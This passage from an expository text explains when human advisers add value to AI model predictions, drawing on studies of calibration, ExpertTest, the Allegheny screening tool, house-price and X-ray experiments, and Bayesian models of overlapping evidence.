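If the aim is only to make people follow a strong model more, an honest confidence score may not be the most effective tool. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, who found that people made more accurate decisions when an AI appeared more confident than it was. Exaggerated confidence can help people who under-use good advice, but it would also make them follow the model on cases where they know better.

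Nizri and colleagues tested whether calibrating a model changes what people do. In one experiment, 150 people saw the predicted chance of rain on 20 days and rated how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. In another, 175 people said how likely they were to approve loans, and could revise their answer after seeing the predicted chance of repayment. Calibration made almost no difference to how closely people's actions followed the predictions, and no significant difference to how much they said they trusted the model.

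One reason may be that the original predictions were already fairly well calibrated. They were off by about 9 percentage points on average for rain and 6 for loans, and calibration reduced both to below 1. People may not react to corrections that small.

People's actions followed the predictions significantly more closely when the researchers made the calibrated probabilities more extreme than when they used calibration alone. The change was meant to offset a bias described by prospect theory, a psychological account of how people make risky choices, in which people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. For example, if people react to a stated 90% as though it were 80%, the system displays 90% when the true figure is 80%. The displayed numbers were therefore no longer calibrated. The researchers measured only how closely actions followed predictions, so the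 experiments do not show whether people made better decisions.

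## Knowledge that the model does not have

Calibrated trust could not make Ann more accurate than the model, because there was no kind of case that she judged better. An adviser who knows something relevant that the model lacks does have such cases, even if she is less accurate overall. The most she can contribute is the marginal value of her information:

v(H | A) = v(H, A) − v(A).

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* defines v(A) as how much an ideal decision-maker can reduce her expected loss by using the model's output, and v(H, A) as how much she can reduce it by using both the model's output and the person's information. Both reductions are relative to the expected loss of a decision-maker who knows nothing about the individual case and makes the same decision every time. The difference, v(H, A) − v(A), is what the person's information adds.

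### Accuracy is a poor guide to contribution

The formula does not include the person's accuracy. Suppose a model judges 100 patients, and a hospital can ask either a specialist or a nurse for a second opinion. The specialist reads the same test results as the model and is right only on patients the model also gets right. The nurse cannot interpret the results, so she guesses for all but 10 patients, who have told her something that determines the right answer.

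| | Patients | Model right | Specialist right | Nurse right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient told the nurse | 10 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| All others | 90 | 78 | 76 | 45 |
| Total | 100 | 80 | 78 | 55 |

The specialist is almost as accurate as the model but contributes nothing, since the model is right whenever they disagree. The nurse is barely more accurate than chance overall, but if the hospital follows her on the 10 patients who spoke to her and the model on the rest, it gets 10 + 78 = 88 right, so her information adds 8 points.

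Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, derive a general condition under which a person adds nothing to the AI's judgment. In their mathematical model, the person and the AI each hold a set of clues about a yes-or-no question. Someone who combines the two sets perfectly will be more accurate than the AI alone, unless the AI's clues already include all of the person's. In that case, the ideal weight on the person's opinion is zero, however expert they are.

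A person's information can be worth more when combined with a model's than on its own. *A Bayesian Framework* describes a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000. A physician and a model, using independent evidence, each flag 70% of the people who are ill and 1% of those who are healthy. One flag raises the chance of illness to only 6.5%, but two flags raise it to 83.1%. If treatment makes sense only above 50%, a single flag would never change the decision, so each is worth nothing alone. In a million people, both would flag about 490 who are ill and 100 who are healthy. Treating those people gives about 390 more correct decisions than treating nobody.

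In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) estimate the marginal value from data. They treat a person's recorded decisions as her signal, reasoning that any information she uses will make her decisions vary. Their measure therefore leaves out anything she knows but does not act on.

They also tested the reverse case, what a model adds to people, by having 421 participants estimate house prices. Two models were about equally accurate, with average errors of 14.3% and 14.5%, but one used two features that the researchers had disguised so people could not interpret them. The researchers estimated that this model could add more than twice as much to people's own judgements as the other. But people's errors fell only slightly more with it, by 6.2 percentage points compared with 6.0 for the other model.

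### A crude judgement that contains useful information

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, use a simple equation to show how a person can lose to a model and still know something that no model with the same inputs could supply. The outcome is

Y = X + U + noise,

where X and U are independent. The model's only input is X. The person observes both X and U, but she uses them crudely, registering only whether each is positive or negative:

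her estimate = sign(X) + sign(U) + her own noise.

For example, let Y be how many days longer or shorter than average a patient will stay in hospital. The laboratory results, X, shift the stay by −6, −2, +2 or +6 days, each equally likely. The situation at home, U, shifts it by −2 days if the patient has help and +2 if not, also equally likely. Chance adds or subtracts one more day. The best prediction from the laboratory results is X, so the model predicts X. The physician adds a day for bad results and subtracts one for good results, adds a day if the patient has no help at home and subtracts one if the patient does, and then errs at random by a day in either direction.

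Her estimates are poor, with an average squared error of 16, compared with 5 for the model. Doubling every estimate is the best correction available to someone who has only her estimates, and it still leaves an error of 13.

Suppose a patient's results point to 6 extra days, but the patient has help at home. The model predicts +6, while the physician says either +1 or −1. The bad results account for +1 of her estimate, so subtracting this leaves 0 or −2. We learn nothing from a 0, which is possible with or without help at home, but a −2 is possible only with help, so we should then lower the model's prediction from 6 to 4. We can infer the situation at home from her estimate in half of all cases, and adjusting the prediction in those cases reduces the average squared error from 5 to 3.

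| Information in use | Average squared error | Value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 0 |
| Physician's estimate | 13 | v(H) = 12 |
| Model's prediction | 5 | v(A) = 20 |
| Both | 3 | v(H, A) = 22 |

The physician's marginal value is 22 − 20 = 2. More data or a better algorithm could not replace it, because the laboratory results contain no information about who has help at home. No model that uses X alone can get its average squared error below 5.

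Another physician ignores the situation at home, and his estimate is sign(X) plus noise. His average squared error is 19, only a little worse than her 16, but he adds nothing to the model. Both look like weak forecasters whom the hospital could do without. Comparing their accuracy with the model's is not enough to tell them apart, and Alur and colleagues devised a statistical test for this purpose.

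### Three conditions

For private information to improve on a model, it must meet three conditions:

1. It bears on the outcome. A physician may know a patient's favourite football team, but this will not help her predict the length of his stay.
2. It is absent from the model's inputs, and the model cannot infer it from them. Marital status in the 2020 income experiment probably failed this condition for the most part.
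3. It helps on cases the model gets wrong. If everything the nurse heard had confirmed answers that the model already had right, following her would have changed nothing.

Unrecorded facts, facts newer than the model's data, and knowledge that one of the model's inputs is wrong can all meet these conditions. A person may also interpret the same inputs better than the model does. This is a difference in ability rather than information, so it fails the second condition, but the person's judgment can still improve on a particular model's output.

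### Facts that nobody recorded

Alur and colleagues studied emergency physicians deciding whether to admit patients with acute bleeding in the digestive tract. A standard risk score with nine inputs was arguably more accurate than the physicians at identifying the patients who needed hospital care. Even so, the researchers found strong evidence that the physicians' decisions contained useful information missing from the score.

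This doesn't show what the physicians knew that the model didn't. Some of it may have come from conversation, and some may have been in the hospital's records but not among the nine inputs. A model that used the whole record could use the recorded information, but not what the physicians learned only from conversation.

In *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration*, Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2024) controlled which information participants had and the model lacked. Participants recruited online estimated the prices of 15 houses with help from a model trained on thousands of other houses. The model and all participants had each house's street, city, number of bedrooms and bathrooms, and floor area. A randomly chosen group of participants also saw a photograph of each house, which the researchers had withheld from the model. Participants gave an estimate, saw the model's estimate with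 a range showing its uncertainty, and then gave a final estimate. The analysis covers 101 people, 48 with photographs and 53 without.

| Average error | People alone | Model alone | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without photograph | $251,282 | $163,080 | $160,095 |
| With photograph | $200,510 | $163,080 | $148,009 |

Even with photographs, people alone were much less accurate than the model. But the estimates they made jointly with the model were significantly better than the model's own, by about $15,000. Without photographs, the improvement was about $3,000, which could easily be due to chance. Both groups saw how uncertain the model was, so the photographs explain the larger improvement, rather than better information about when to trust the model.

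The photographs reduced people's own errors by about $51,000 but joint errors by only $12,000, probably in part because the photographs and the model's estimate corrected some of the same mistakes, such as badly misjudging how grand or modest a house was. People also lost some of the benefit when they combined their own estimates with the model's. Those with photographs gained an average of $27,860 per house by using their own estimates where these were closer to the true price, but lost a net $12,789 of this, mainly by making the model's estimate worse on other houses.

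The experiment is good evidence that people can use private information, at least when they know exactly what the model is missing, as these participants did. It is weaker evidence of how large the gain would be elsewhere. The comparison with the model uses the same 15 houses throughout, and the significance test accounts for chance differences between participants but not between houses. Also, the photographs were private only because the researchers withheld them from the model.

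### Newer facts and wrong inputs

A model's information can be out of date because the patterns it learned no longer hold, or because the facts about the case have changed since someone entered them. Professor Glotz's broken leg is an example of the second.

Both can happen with the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which a county in Pennsylvania introduced in August 2016 for its child-welfare hotline. When someone reports possible abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether the county should investigate, with the help of the tool's risk score from 1 to 20. Its developers trained the tool on reports from April 2010 to July 2014. Its inputs come from official records, such as the family's past contact with welfare services and the criminal courts, while the caller may describe something that happened an hour ago.

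De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that even the recorded facts changed as a case developed. For instance, the county might later identify a different adult as the perpetrator. A worker on the phone could learn this before the database was updated, but the study does not measure how much this newer information improved decisions.

Its main subject is a technical fault. For some time after the launch, the tool's database queries sometimes returned zeros instead of a family's real history, so some workers saw the wrong score. The errors were often small. The researchers later recalculated the scores and compared them with what workers had seen and done, in an analysis of 11,802 reports.

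Workers could use the call, the displayed score and the county's records, which still contained the correct history. They could not see which values the tool had used, and it did not explain its score. If the tool predicted a high enough risk that a child would have to be removed from home, it also marked the case for mandatory investigation, and a worker then needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

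Workers often overrode this mark. They did not investigate 34% of all marked cases, or 43% of the cases that the tool marked by mistake because of the fault, so they overrode mistaken marks more often than correct ones. They still investigated more than half of the mistakenly marked cases, though some of those investigations may have been justified for other reasons.

Workers were better at catching scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the rest. They were about equally likely to investigate cases that should have carried the mandatory mark whatever score they saw, even when the displayed risk of removal was more than 12 points too low. When scores were too high, workers clearly adjusted for the error only in the top band.

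The workers may have achieved this without noticing that a score was wrong, by reading a family's record, listening to the caller and reaching their own view. Either way, they had the correct facts in cases where the tool was using wrong ones.

The outcomes of the investigations suggest that these were good decisions. Among families with displayed scores between 11 and 15, investigators offered services to more than half of those whose score had been too low, but to only 15% of the others. This evidence is weaker than it looks because it covers only the families that workers chose to investigate, and because the investigators may have relied on the same records as the workers.

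The study also does not measure how good the decisions would have been if the county had always followed the score. So it shows that people can protect a decision against faulty inputs, but not that they improve on a tool that works properly. Once the county corrects a fault, workers no longer add value by catching it, although they may still catch the next one. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that these workers had learned to assess calls before the tool existed. People who have always had a score might be less able to assess calls without one.

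### Better reading of the same inputs

A radiologist may notice something in an X-ray that a model misses, even though both have the same image. Her judgement then adds value beyond the model's output, so v(H | A) is positive. But it adds no value beyond the image itself, because an ideal model would extract everything the image contains. Her judgement therefore stops adding value once someone builds a model that detects what she notices.

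Guo and colleagues looked for such contributions in chest X-rays. They trained five image models on 12,228 X-rays to predict the results of two blood tests, then tested whether radiologists' written reports improved the predictions. The reports added information to all five models, and vice versa. Radiologists often know some of a patient's history, so the information their reports added may not come from ability alone.

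In the second experiment by Hemmer and colleagues, people and the model had the same information. Participants sorted 15 distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as dog, car or airplane. They gave their own answer, saw the model's answer without a confidence score, and then gave a final answer. The researchers trained one model in the usual way and trained a second, "complementary" model on people's answers as well, so that it would do well on images that people find difficult. They chose the 15 images so that both models were equally accurate on them. The analysis covers 144 people, 76 with the ordinary model and 68 with the complementary one.

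| Accuracy | People alone | Model alone | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 70.0% | 73.3% | 75.3% |
| Complementary model | 70.5% | 73.3% | 85.4% |

Both joint scores were significantly higher than the model's own, but the gain was about 2 points with the ordinary model and 12 with the complementary one. The two groups of people were equally accurate, as were the two models, so the difference must come from which images each model got wrong. Unaided people were right on about 24% of the images that the ordinary model got wrong and about 93% of those that the complementary model got wrong.

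Luck explains little of this, because someone guessing among 16 categories would be right on only about 1 image in 16. People could also often see for themselves that the model was wrong. For example, someone who clearly recognizes a dog can reject the answer "car" without a confidence score.

The large gain depended on the choice of images. On the full test set, the complementary model was right 66% of the time, against 73% for the ordinary one. Staff using the complementary model would therefore have to correct enough of its extra errors to make up a gap of about 7 points.

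## How to test whether an adviser knows something the model does not

To find out whether an adviser such as a physician knows something the model does not, we need to compare patients whose inputs to the model are the same. If her opinion still separates those who do well from those who do badly, she must be using information the model lacks. Comparing her accuracy with the model's does not show this. Both physicians who estimated hospital stays were less accurate than the model, but one of them could still have improved its predictions. A physician who is more accurate than a model may only be interpreting the same inputs better.

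### Swapping predictions between identical cases

Alur and colleagues turned this idea into a statistical test called ExpertTest. It starts from a null hypothesis, an assumption that the data may refute: once we know the model's inputs, the expert's prediction carries no further information about the outcome. With X for the inputs, Y for the outcome and Ŷ for the expert's prediction, statisticians write this as

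Y ⊥ Ŷ | X.

If this is true, the expert may still be accurate, but only because her predictions follow the inputs. Among patients with identical inputs, those she wants to admit will be no sicker on average than those she would send home.

The hypothesis refers to the inputs but not to any particular model, so evidence against it is evidence that the expert could add something to any model that uses those inputs, however sophisticated.

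The test has five steps:

1. Pair up cases whose inputs are identical or nearly so, using each case only once.
2. Count the expert's mistakes on these cases.
3. Toss a coin for each pair. If it lands heads, swap the expert's two predictions but leave the outcomes where they are.
4. Count the mistakes in the shuffled data.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, and work out how often the shuffled data contain fewer mistakes than the real data. Settle ties by tossing a coin.

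If the expert knows nothing beyond the inputs, her predictions for two patients with identical inputs could just as well have been swapped. Her actual predictions should then contain about as many mistakes as a typical shuffle, in which predictions are randomly swapped within such pairs. If nearly every shuffle contains more mistakes, she probably used other information to decide which patient got which prediction.

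Suppose a physician has decided whether to admit each patient in eight pairs, where the two patients in a pair have identical inputs. She makes a mistake if she sends home someone who needed hospital care or admits someone who did not.

| Pairs | First patient | Second patient | Mistakes per pair | Mistakes after a swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Needed care, admitted | Did not, sent home | 0 | 2 |
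| 1 | Needed care, sent home | Did not, admitted | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | Needed care, admitted | Did not, admitted | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | Did not, admitted | Did not, sent home | 1 | 1 |

She made 4 mistakes in all. Swapping the decisions in either of the last two pairs changes nothing, so we can leave those pairs out. In each of the other six, a coin toss decides whether the decisions end up the right way round, which gives 64 equally likely results. In 1 of the 64, all six pairs are the right way round and there are fewer than 4 mistakes. In another 6, exactly one pair is the wrong way round and there are 4 mistakes, as in the real data. Counting half of these ties, the share of results with fewer mistakes than she made is (1 + 3)/64, or about 6%, which narrowly misses the usual 5% standard. If she had also been right about the sixth pair, the share would have been below 1%.

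Every swap that changes the number of errors either adds one missed patient and one needless admission or removes one of each. The result therefore doesn't depend on how much worse we think it is to miss a patient than to admit one needlessly.

### The bleeding study

Alur and colleagues ran the test on their 3,617 emergency patients with digestive bleeding, who came to one of three hospitals between 2014 and 2018. The nine-input risk score was the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which runs from 0 to 23 and uses two blood tests, blood pressure, pulse, sex and four signs or conditions, such as fainting and liver disease. Guidelines suggest that patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home.

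Patients counted as needing admission if they required urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and returned with bleeding within 30 days. About 42% of patients met this definition. The table compares the physicians' decisions with rules that admit everyone above a certain score.

| Who is admitted | Share admitted | Correct decisions | Admitted, of those who needed it | Sent home, of those who did not |
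|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians' choice | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The last rule is the most accurate, but no hospital would want it, because it sends home more than a quarter of the patients who need care. The rule in the guidelines is a fairer comparison, because it is correct 5 percentage points more often than the physicians and misses only slightly more patients who need care. A hospital that looked only at this table might well base its decisions on the score alone.

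ExpertTest suggests the opposite. Among the 100 closest pairs, only 6 could affect the result. The physicians were right about 5 of them and wrong about 1, as in the example above, and the test gave a p-value of .061. With 1,000 pairs, all with identical inputs, they were right about 42 and wrong about 2 (p < .001), which is strong evidence that they had information the model lacked.

This result does not show that the physicians had much extra information. If we shuffled the decisions at random, we would expect 44 mistakes in those 44 pairs, and the physicians made 4. They avoided 40 mistakes among 2,000 patients, or 2 in every 100. The number is small partly because they admitted nearly everybody, so few pairs contained one patient admitted and one sent home, and the physicians may have known more than their decisions revealed.

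The physicians' extra information may come from the blood tests, since the score reduces the results to a few coarse levels but a physician can see the exact values. The researchers repeated the test with exact values. No two patients matched perfectly, so they used the 1,000 closest pairs. The physicians were right on 36 of these pairs and wrong on 6, so the coarse levels probably don't explain the physicians' advantage. Knowing who takes blood thinners might explain it, because these drugs make severe bleeding more likely and the score ignores them.

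A more awkward problem is that admission could affect the recorded outcome. Only admitted patients could receive urgent treatment in hospital, while those sent home counted as needing care only if they died or returned to the same hospital system. Some patients the physicians wrongly sent home may have sought care elsewhere, which would make the physicians look better informed than they were. The researchers think this bias is small because specialists usually decided on the treatment and the three hospitals belong to the region's dominant network.

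The test can find extra knowledge where there is none if the pairs match poorly, because swapping predictions between patients with different inputs adds mistakes even if the expert knows nothing extra. In simulations with 500 cases and an expert who had no extra knowledge, pairing all the cases, however poor the match, produced this error every time. The test can also miss real knowledge in small samples. With 1,200 simulated cases whose inputs were useless for prediction, it had an 80% chance of detecting an expert who got about 60% of pairs right. With 200 cases, she had to get about 75% right for the same chance of detection.

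Alur and colleagues call extra information a necessary condition for complementarity. Someone still has to use that information, and the test does not provide a rule for doing so or identify the patients about whom the physicians know more.

### Cases that no model can tell apart

Identifying those patients is difficult because few of them have identical inputs. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, sorted 2,893 of the bleeding patients into 669 groups with the same nine inputs, most containing only a handful. Testing each group separately at the 5% level would produce about 33 false alarms by chance.

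Grouping patients by their overall Glasgow-Blatchford score gives larger groups. The physicians' decisions were informative at most scores, including those just above and below the recommended threshold, where a second opinion matters most. But this shows only that physicians can add information to the score. Another model with the same inputs might already provide that information.

Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, describe a compromise between these two approaches. The analyst first chooses a class of models that would be practical to use, such as all decision trees that ask at most three questions. She then looks for groups of cases within which none of these models can predict the outcome. Formally, a group S is indistinguishable if

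|Cov(f(X), Y | X in S)| ≤ α

for every model f in the class, where α is a small tolerance. The covariance measures whether the model's output and the outcome tend to rise and fall together. If an expert's predictions do vary with the outcome inside such a group, she is contributing something that no model in the class can.

The method also gives a minimum for how much the physician contributes. Suppose a group contains 100 patients, 50 of them ill, and the models cannot tell which ones are ill. Their best prediction is a 50% chance of illness for everyone, which has an average squared error of 0.25. The physician suspects illness in 35 of the 50 ill patients and 15 of the 50 others. Changing the prediction to 70% for the patients she suspects and 30% for the rest reduces the error to 0.21.

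A straight-line fit to the expert's predictions reduces the squared error by at least 4 × Cov(Y, Ŷ)² compared with the best model in the class, apart from a small allowance for α. Here the covariance is 0.35 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.1, so the guaranteed improvement is 0.04, which equals the improvement we found. If the covariance is zero, the fit gives the expert's predictions no weight.

For the bleeding patients, Alur and colleagues used the class of three-question decision trees, which reduced more than 5,000 possible combinations of patient characteristics to seven groups. The physicians' decisions still added information. A hospital can realistically check seven groups and decide for which ones to ask a physician.

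### Eight algorithms and three radiologists

Alur and colleagues tried the method on 500 chest X-rays, looking for a partly or fully collapsed lung. Their class of models was eight leading algorithms from a public competition. They took the majority opinion of five radiologists as the correct answer and compared three other radiologists with the algorithms. Overall, they found no significant difference between the two groups.

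But there was a group of 148 X-rays, almost 30% of the total, on which all eight algorithms gave the answer "yes". The radiologists did better here according to the researchers' measure, a correlation that is zero for anyone who gives the same answer every time. The published percentages imply the following counts:

| | Collapsed lungs found (of 106) | Others cleared (of 42) | Correct (of 148) |
|---|---|---|---|
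| Each algorithm | 106 | 0 | 106 |
| Radiologist 1 | 89 | 18 | 107 |
| Radiologist 2 | 77 | 20 | 97 |
| Radiologist 3 | 99 | 8 | 107 |

Two radiologists gained one correct answer over the algorithms, and the other lost nine. When the second radiologist answered "no", the lung was collapsed in 29 of 49 cases. If a false alarm and a missed case are equally bad, a hospital should ignore his "no" and treat these patients as ill. His opinion is informative, but not enough to change the decision. It would become valuable if a false alarm were worse than a missed case, or if the hospital wanted probabilities rather than yes-or-no answers.

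This advantage cannot come from private information, because the radiologists and the algorithms both saw only the X-ray. The study used other radiologists' opinions as the correct answer, which may have favoured the radiologists being tested, since people with the same training can make the same mistakes. The results were similar for fluid around the lungs and solidified lung tissue, and inconclusive for two other conditions.

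In another of the study's examples, participants looked at photographs of groups that had just attempted an escape-room puzzle and guessed whether each group had succeeded. The models had only 33 features of each photograph, such as the number of people in it. The best-performing set of participants was right 67.3% of the time, compared with 72.2% for a model that no five-question decision tree could noticeably improve. Yet among photographs that this model gave about the same chance of success, people's guesses helped to predict the outcome.

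### Measuring unused information

ExpertTest gives a p-value, but someone deciding whether to pay for an adviser needs to know how much her information is worth. To estimate this, Guo and colleagues train one statistical model to predict the outcome from a party's decisions alone and another to predict it from those decisions plus a further signal. They choose the best action under each model and compare the payoffs. The difference is the value of the information in the signal that the party did not use.

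In one example, more than 5,500 people had judged whether videos were genuine or deepfakes, with and without an AI's prediction. The researchers compared people's own judgements, the AI's predictions and the joint decisions against the best possible use of all the available information, including seven features of each video. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the value of that information, and people's own judgements contained about 15%. The joint decisions contained only about 30%, so people lost more than half of the value that the AI's predictions offered.

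The features also suggest which clues each party overlooked. Knowing that a face flickered would have improved people's judgements more than the AI's, which suggests that people made less use of this clue.

Guo and colleagues then tested whether pointing out unused information helps people. In their house-price experiment, each participant estimated the prices of 12 houses, then revised the estimates after seeing an AI's. Some also saw a common type of explanation called SHAP, which showed how many dollars each feature added to or subtracted from the AI's estimate. Others saw the same figures with some features highlighted. These were the features that gave the AI's estimate information missing from guesses the researchers had collected earlier from other people.

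For the AI that used two features disguised from participants, the results were:

| Shown with the AI's estimate | Reduction in people's error (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 5.96 | 5.50 to 6.42 |
| SHAP | 5.88 | 5.47 to 6.28 |
| SHAP with highlights | 6.94 | 6.50 to 7.38 |

The ordinary explanation made no difference, but the highlights reduced people's error by about 1 point more. With the other AI, which had less to add to what people already knew, the highlights reduced error by only 5.31 points, compared with an average of 5.96 across all three displays, so people probably did worse with the highlights than without them. Highlighting unused information seems to help only when there is enough of it.

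The researchers call the experiment a proof of concept because they themselves disguised the two features. The experiment also measures only the gain over people working alone.

### When the adviser's action changes the outcome

All of these methods treat the expert's decision as a prediction. But a college adviser who tells a student to drop a course is trying to change the outcome, which makes the results much harder to interpret.

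*Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) adapted ExpertTest to an advising programme at Georgia State University, where software flagged students at risk and advisers decided what to do. The analysis covers 424 students and 3,507 meetings, and advisers recorded which of 20 actions they had taken at each meeting. The study paired students with similar records and swapped the advisers' actions between them, instead of the advisers' predictions.

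Five of the 20 actions were significantly related to the student's later grades or re-enrolment. These five made up 67% of all recorded actions, and the researchers describe them as potentially "expertly targeted". An action is expertly targeted if it helps the student, the adviser chose it because of information the algorithm did not have, and it helps more because it was chosen on that basis.

The test cannot establish any of these conditions by itself. Suppose three colleges each have 100 students with identical records. At each college, advisers recommend a timetable to 50 students, of whom 40 re-enrol, while only 20 of the other 50 do. The explanations differ:

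- At the first college, advisers chose students at random, and a recommendation raises anyone's chance of returning from 40% to 80%.
- At the second, the recommendation has no effect, but students who already planned to return asked for one.
- At the third, advisers used their conversations to pick the students whom a recommendation would help.

Only the third college has expertly targeted advice, but all three produce the same data. Schechtman and colleagues prove more generally that no analysis of inputs, actions and outcomes can identify expert targeting without further causal assumptions.

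The second explanation is a concern at Georgia State. Recommending a timetable was one of the five significant actions, and advisers' notes show that students often came in to ask about next term's courses. Such a request is private information that can help an adviser predict who will return, but it doesn't show that her recommendation made anyone more likely to return.

Three of the five actions, including telling a student to make an appointment, were associated with worse outcomes. Advisers' notes suggest that they took these actions because students were already showing signs of trouble, such as missed meetings or unpaid fees, though the actions themselves may have harmed students.

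The notes also contain good examples of knowledge that the software probably lacked. One adviser scheduled a student's classes close together because a health condition made walking difficult. But the study matched students mainly on what the university knew when they enrolled, and it did not have the software's risk predictions. An adviser who had only looked up last term's grades would therefore seem to have extra knowledge, even though a model could have used those grades too.

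Georgia State assigned students to the programme at random, and after six years their graduation rate was 7% higher than that of students with ordinary advising. This difference combines the effects of the software, the extra attention and the advisers' judgement. To separate them, a college would also have to randomize part of the advising, for instance by assigning advisers to students at random, as the researchers suggest, or by randomizing whether some students receive the action their adviser chose.

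## What shared evidence does to the adviser's contribution

The specialist who read the same test results as the model added nothing to it. Other advisers share only part of a model's evidence, and in two papers a team of six researchers has worked out how much such advisers can still add. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, from February 2026, covers numerical estimates. In their later paper, Kong and colleagues cover yes-or-no questions and allow for people who trust the model too much or too little.

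### Clues and overlap

Both papers treat evidence as a collection of clues. When a physician decides whether a patient is seriously ill, a blood test might be one clue and a remark by the patient another. Any clue can mislead, but one misleading clue does not make the others more likely to mislead.

Each clue shifts the odds. Suppose illness and health start out equally likely. If one clue alone would make illness three times as likely as health, and a separate clue alone would make it twice as likely, together they make it 3 × 2 = 6 times as likely, a probability of about 86%. Kong and colleagues use the logarithms of these odds, so the evidence from separate clues adds up. The person's opinion is the sum of the evidence from her clues, and the same is true of the model.

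The capability of the person or the model, written τ, is the number of clues each has multiplied by the average strength of a clue. Someone with capability τ who decides alone is right with probability

Φ(√(τ/2)),

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point x standard deviations above its centre. With no clues, accuracy is 50%. It rises as clues accumulate, because their errors partly cancel out.

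The overlap, λ, is the share of the model's clues that the person also has. If the model has six clues and the person has three of them, λ is 0.5.

### Equal accuracy, unequal contributions

Suppose that a single clue gives the right answer about 64% of the time. The person has four clues (τ = 1) and the model has six (τ = 1.5). Their accuracies alone do not depend on whether they share any clues, but the accuracy of the best joint decision does:

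| | No shared clues (λ = 0) | Three shared clues (λ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 76.0% | 76.0% |
| Model alone | 80.7% | 80.7% |
| Best joint decision | 86.8% | 81.4% |
| Gain over the model | about 6 points | less than 1 point |

To calculate the joint accuracy, let wₕ and wₐ be the weights that the joint decision gives to the person's and the model's opinions. A weight of 1 takes an opinion's odds at face value, while a weight of ½ reduces odds of 9 to 1 to odds of 3 to 1. Kong and colleagues show that

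J = Φ( (wₕτₕ + wₐτₐ) / √(2 × (wₕ²τₕ + wₐ²τₐ + 2wₕwₐλτₐ)) ).

The numerator is how strongly the combined evidence favours the right answer on average, and the denominator is how much that evidence varies by chance from case to case. The joint decision is wrong when chance shifts the evidence towards the wrong answer by more than it favours the right one on average.

Overlap appears only in the last term of the denominator. A shared clue that misleads the person also misleads the model, so their errors reinforce each other instead of cancelling out. Overlap also creates more cases that both get wrong, and choosing between their answers can't correct those.

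The best weights are

wₕ = (τₕ − λτₐ) / (τₕ − λ²τₐ) and wₐ = τₕ(1 − λ) / (τₕ − λ²τₐ).

With no overlap, both weights are 1 and J = Φ(2.5/√5) = 86.8%. With an overlap of 0.5, the weights fall to 0.4 and 0.8, and J = Φ(1.6/√3.2) = 81.4%. The difference τₕ − λτₐ measures the evidence the person has that the model lacks. In the example it is 0.25, the value of her one remaining clue.

The person could contribute more by naming the clue only she has than by giving her overall opinion. With three shared clues, she and the model have seven different clues in total, and a decision that counted each clue once would be right 82.5% of the time. Combining their overall opinions cannot count each clue once, because each opinion mixes shared and unshared clues. Weights of 0.4 on her opinion and 0.8 on the model's count each shared clue 1.2 times, her own clue 0.4 times and each of the model's own clues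 0.8 times. A physician who reports that a patient has nobody at home can therefore add more than twice as much as one who reports only that she would admit him.

### Overlap is not the share of her knowledge that the model has

A person's contribution depends on how many of her clues the model lacks. Overlap is the share of the model's clues that she has, so low overlap doesn't by itself show that she has a lot to add.

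Suppose a physician has ten clues about a patient, six from the hospital's records and four from talking to him. The records contain 24 clues in all. An early model uses 8 of these, chosen more or less at random, so on average it uses 2 of her 6. A later model uses all 24, including her 6. The physician has 25% of the model's clues both times (2 out of 8, then 6 out of 24), but the number of clues that only she has falls from 8 to 4.

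If each clue alone is right about 59% of the time, the early model is right 73.6% of the time and the later one 86.3%. By pooling her clues with the model's, the adviser could add about 8 percentage points to the early model's accuracy but only about 2 to the later one's. Her remaining contribution comes entirely from the conversation.

The two papers prove more generally that if a model improves by drawing more clues at random from the same pool, its expected overlap with a given person stays the same. They therefore treat overlap as a feature of the field of work more than of the model. But *A Bayesian Framework* notes that overlap can change when a model gains access to new kinds of information, or when people start paying attention to different things. For example, a model that could listen to the conversation would also have some of the physician's last four clues.

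At a given capability, lower overlap always makes the joint decision more accurate. The researchers therefore suggest training models to supply what people lack. Hemmer and colleagues built such a model for images, but it was less accurate overall than the ordinary one, so lowering overlap may mean losing some capability.

### Counting the same evidence twice

The analysis so far assumes that the joint decision uses the best possible weights, but people may not know how much of the model's evidence they already have. Economists call it correlation neglect when someone treats two opinions as independent even though they rest partly on the same evidence. *A Bayesian Framework* cites several experiments in which people did this, including one with radiologists.

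Suppose a physician is deciding whether to admit a patient. His blood tests favour admission by 3 to 1, but what he tells her favours sending him home by 4 to 1. Together, the evidence favours home by 4 to 3. The model has the blood tests but not what he told her, so it gives odds of 3 to 1 for admission. Those odds add nothing to what she already knows, so she should still send him home. If she treats them as new evidence, she counts the blood tests twice, multiplying the odds of admission by 3 again, and wrongly concludes that the evidence favours admission by 9 to 4.

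Double-counting shared evidence changes a yes-or-no decision only when that evidence points one way and the rest points the other. These cases include many in which the adviser's private information should have changed the answer.

In the model of Kong and colleagues, a person who ignores overlap completely and takes the model's odds at face value gives both opinions a weight of 1. In the example with three shared clues, this lowers joint accuracy from 81.4% to 81.2%, which is still better than the model alone. With other capabilities and overlaps, she may do worse than the model or worse than she would have done by herself. The researchers divide the possibilities into three regions:

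- **Complementarity:** the joint decision is the most accurate.
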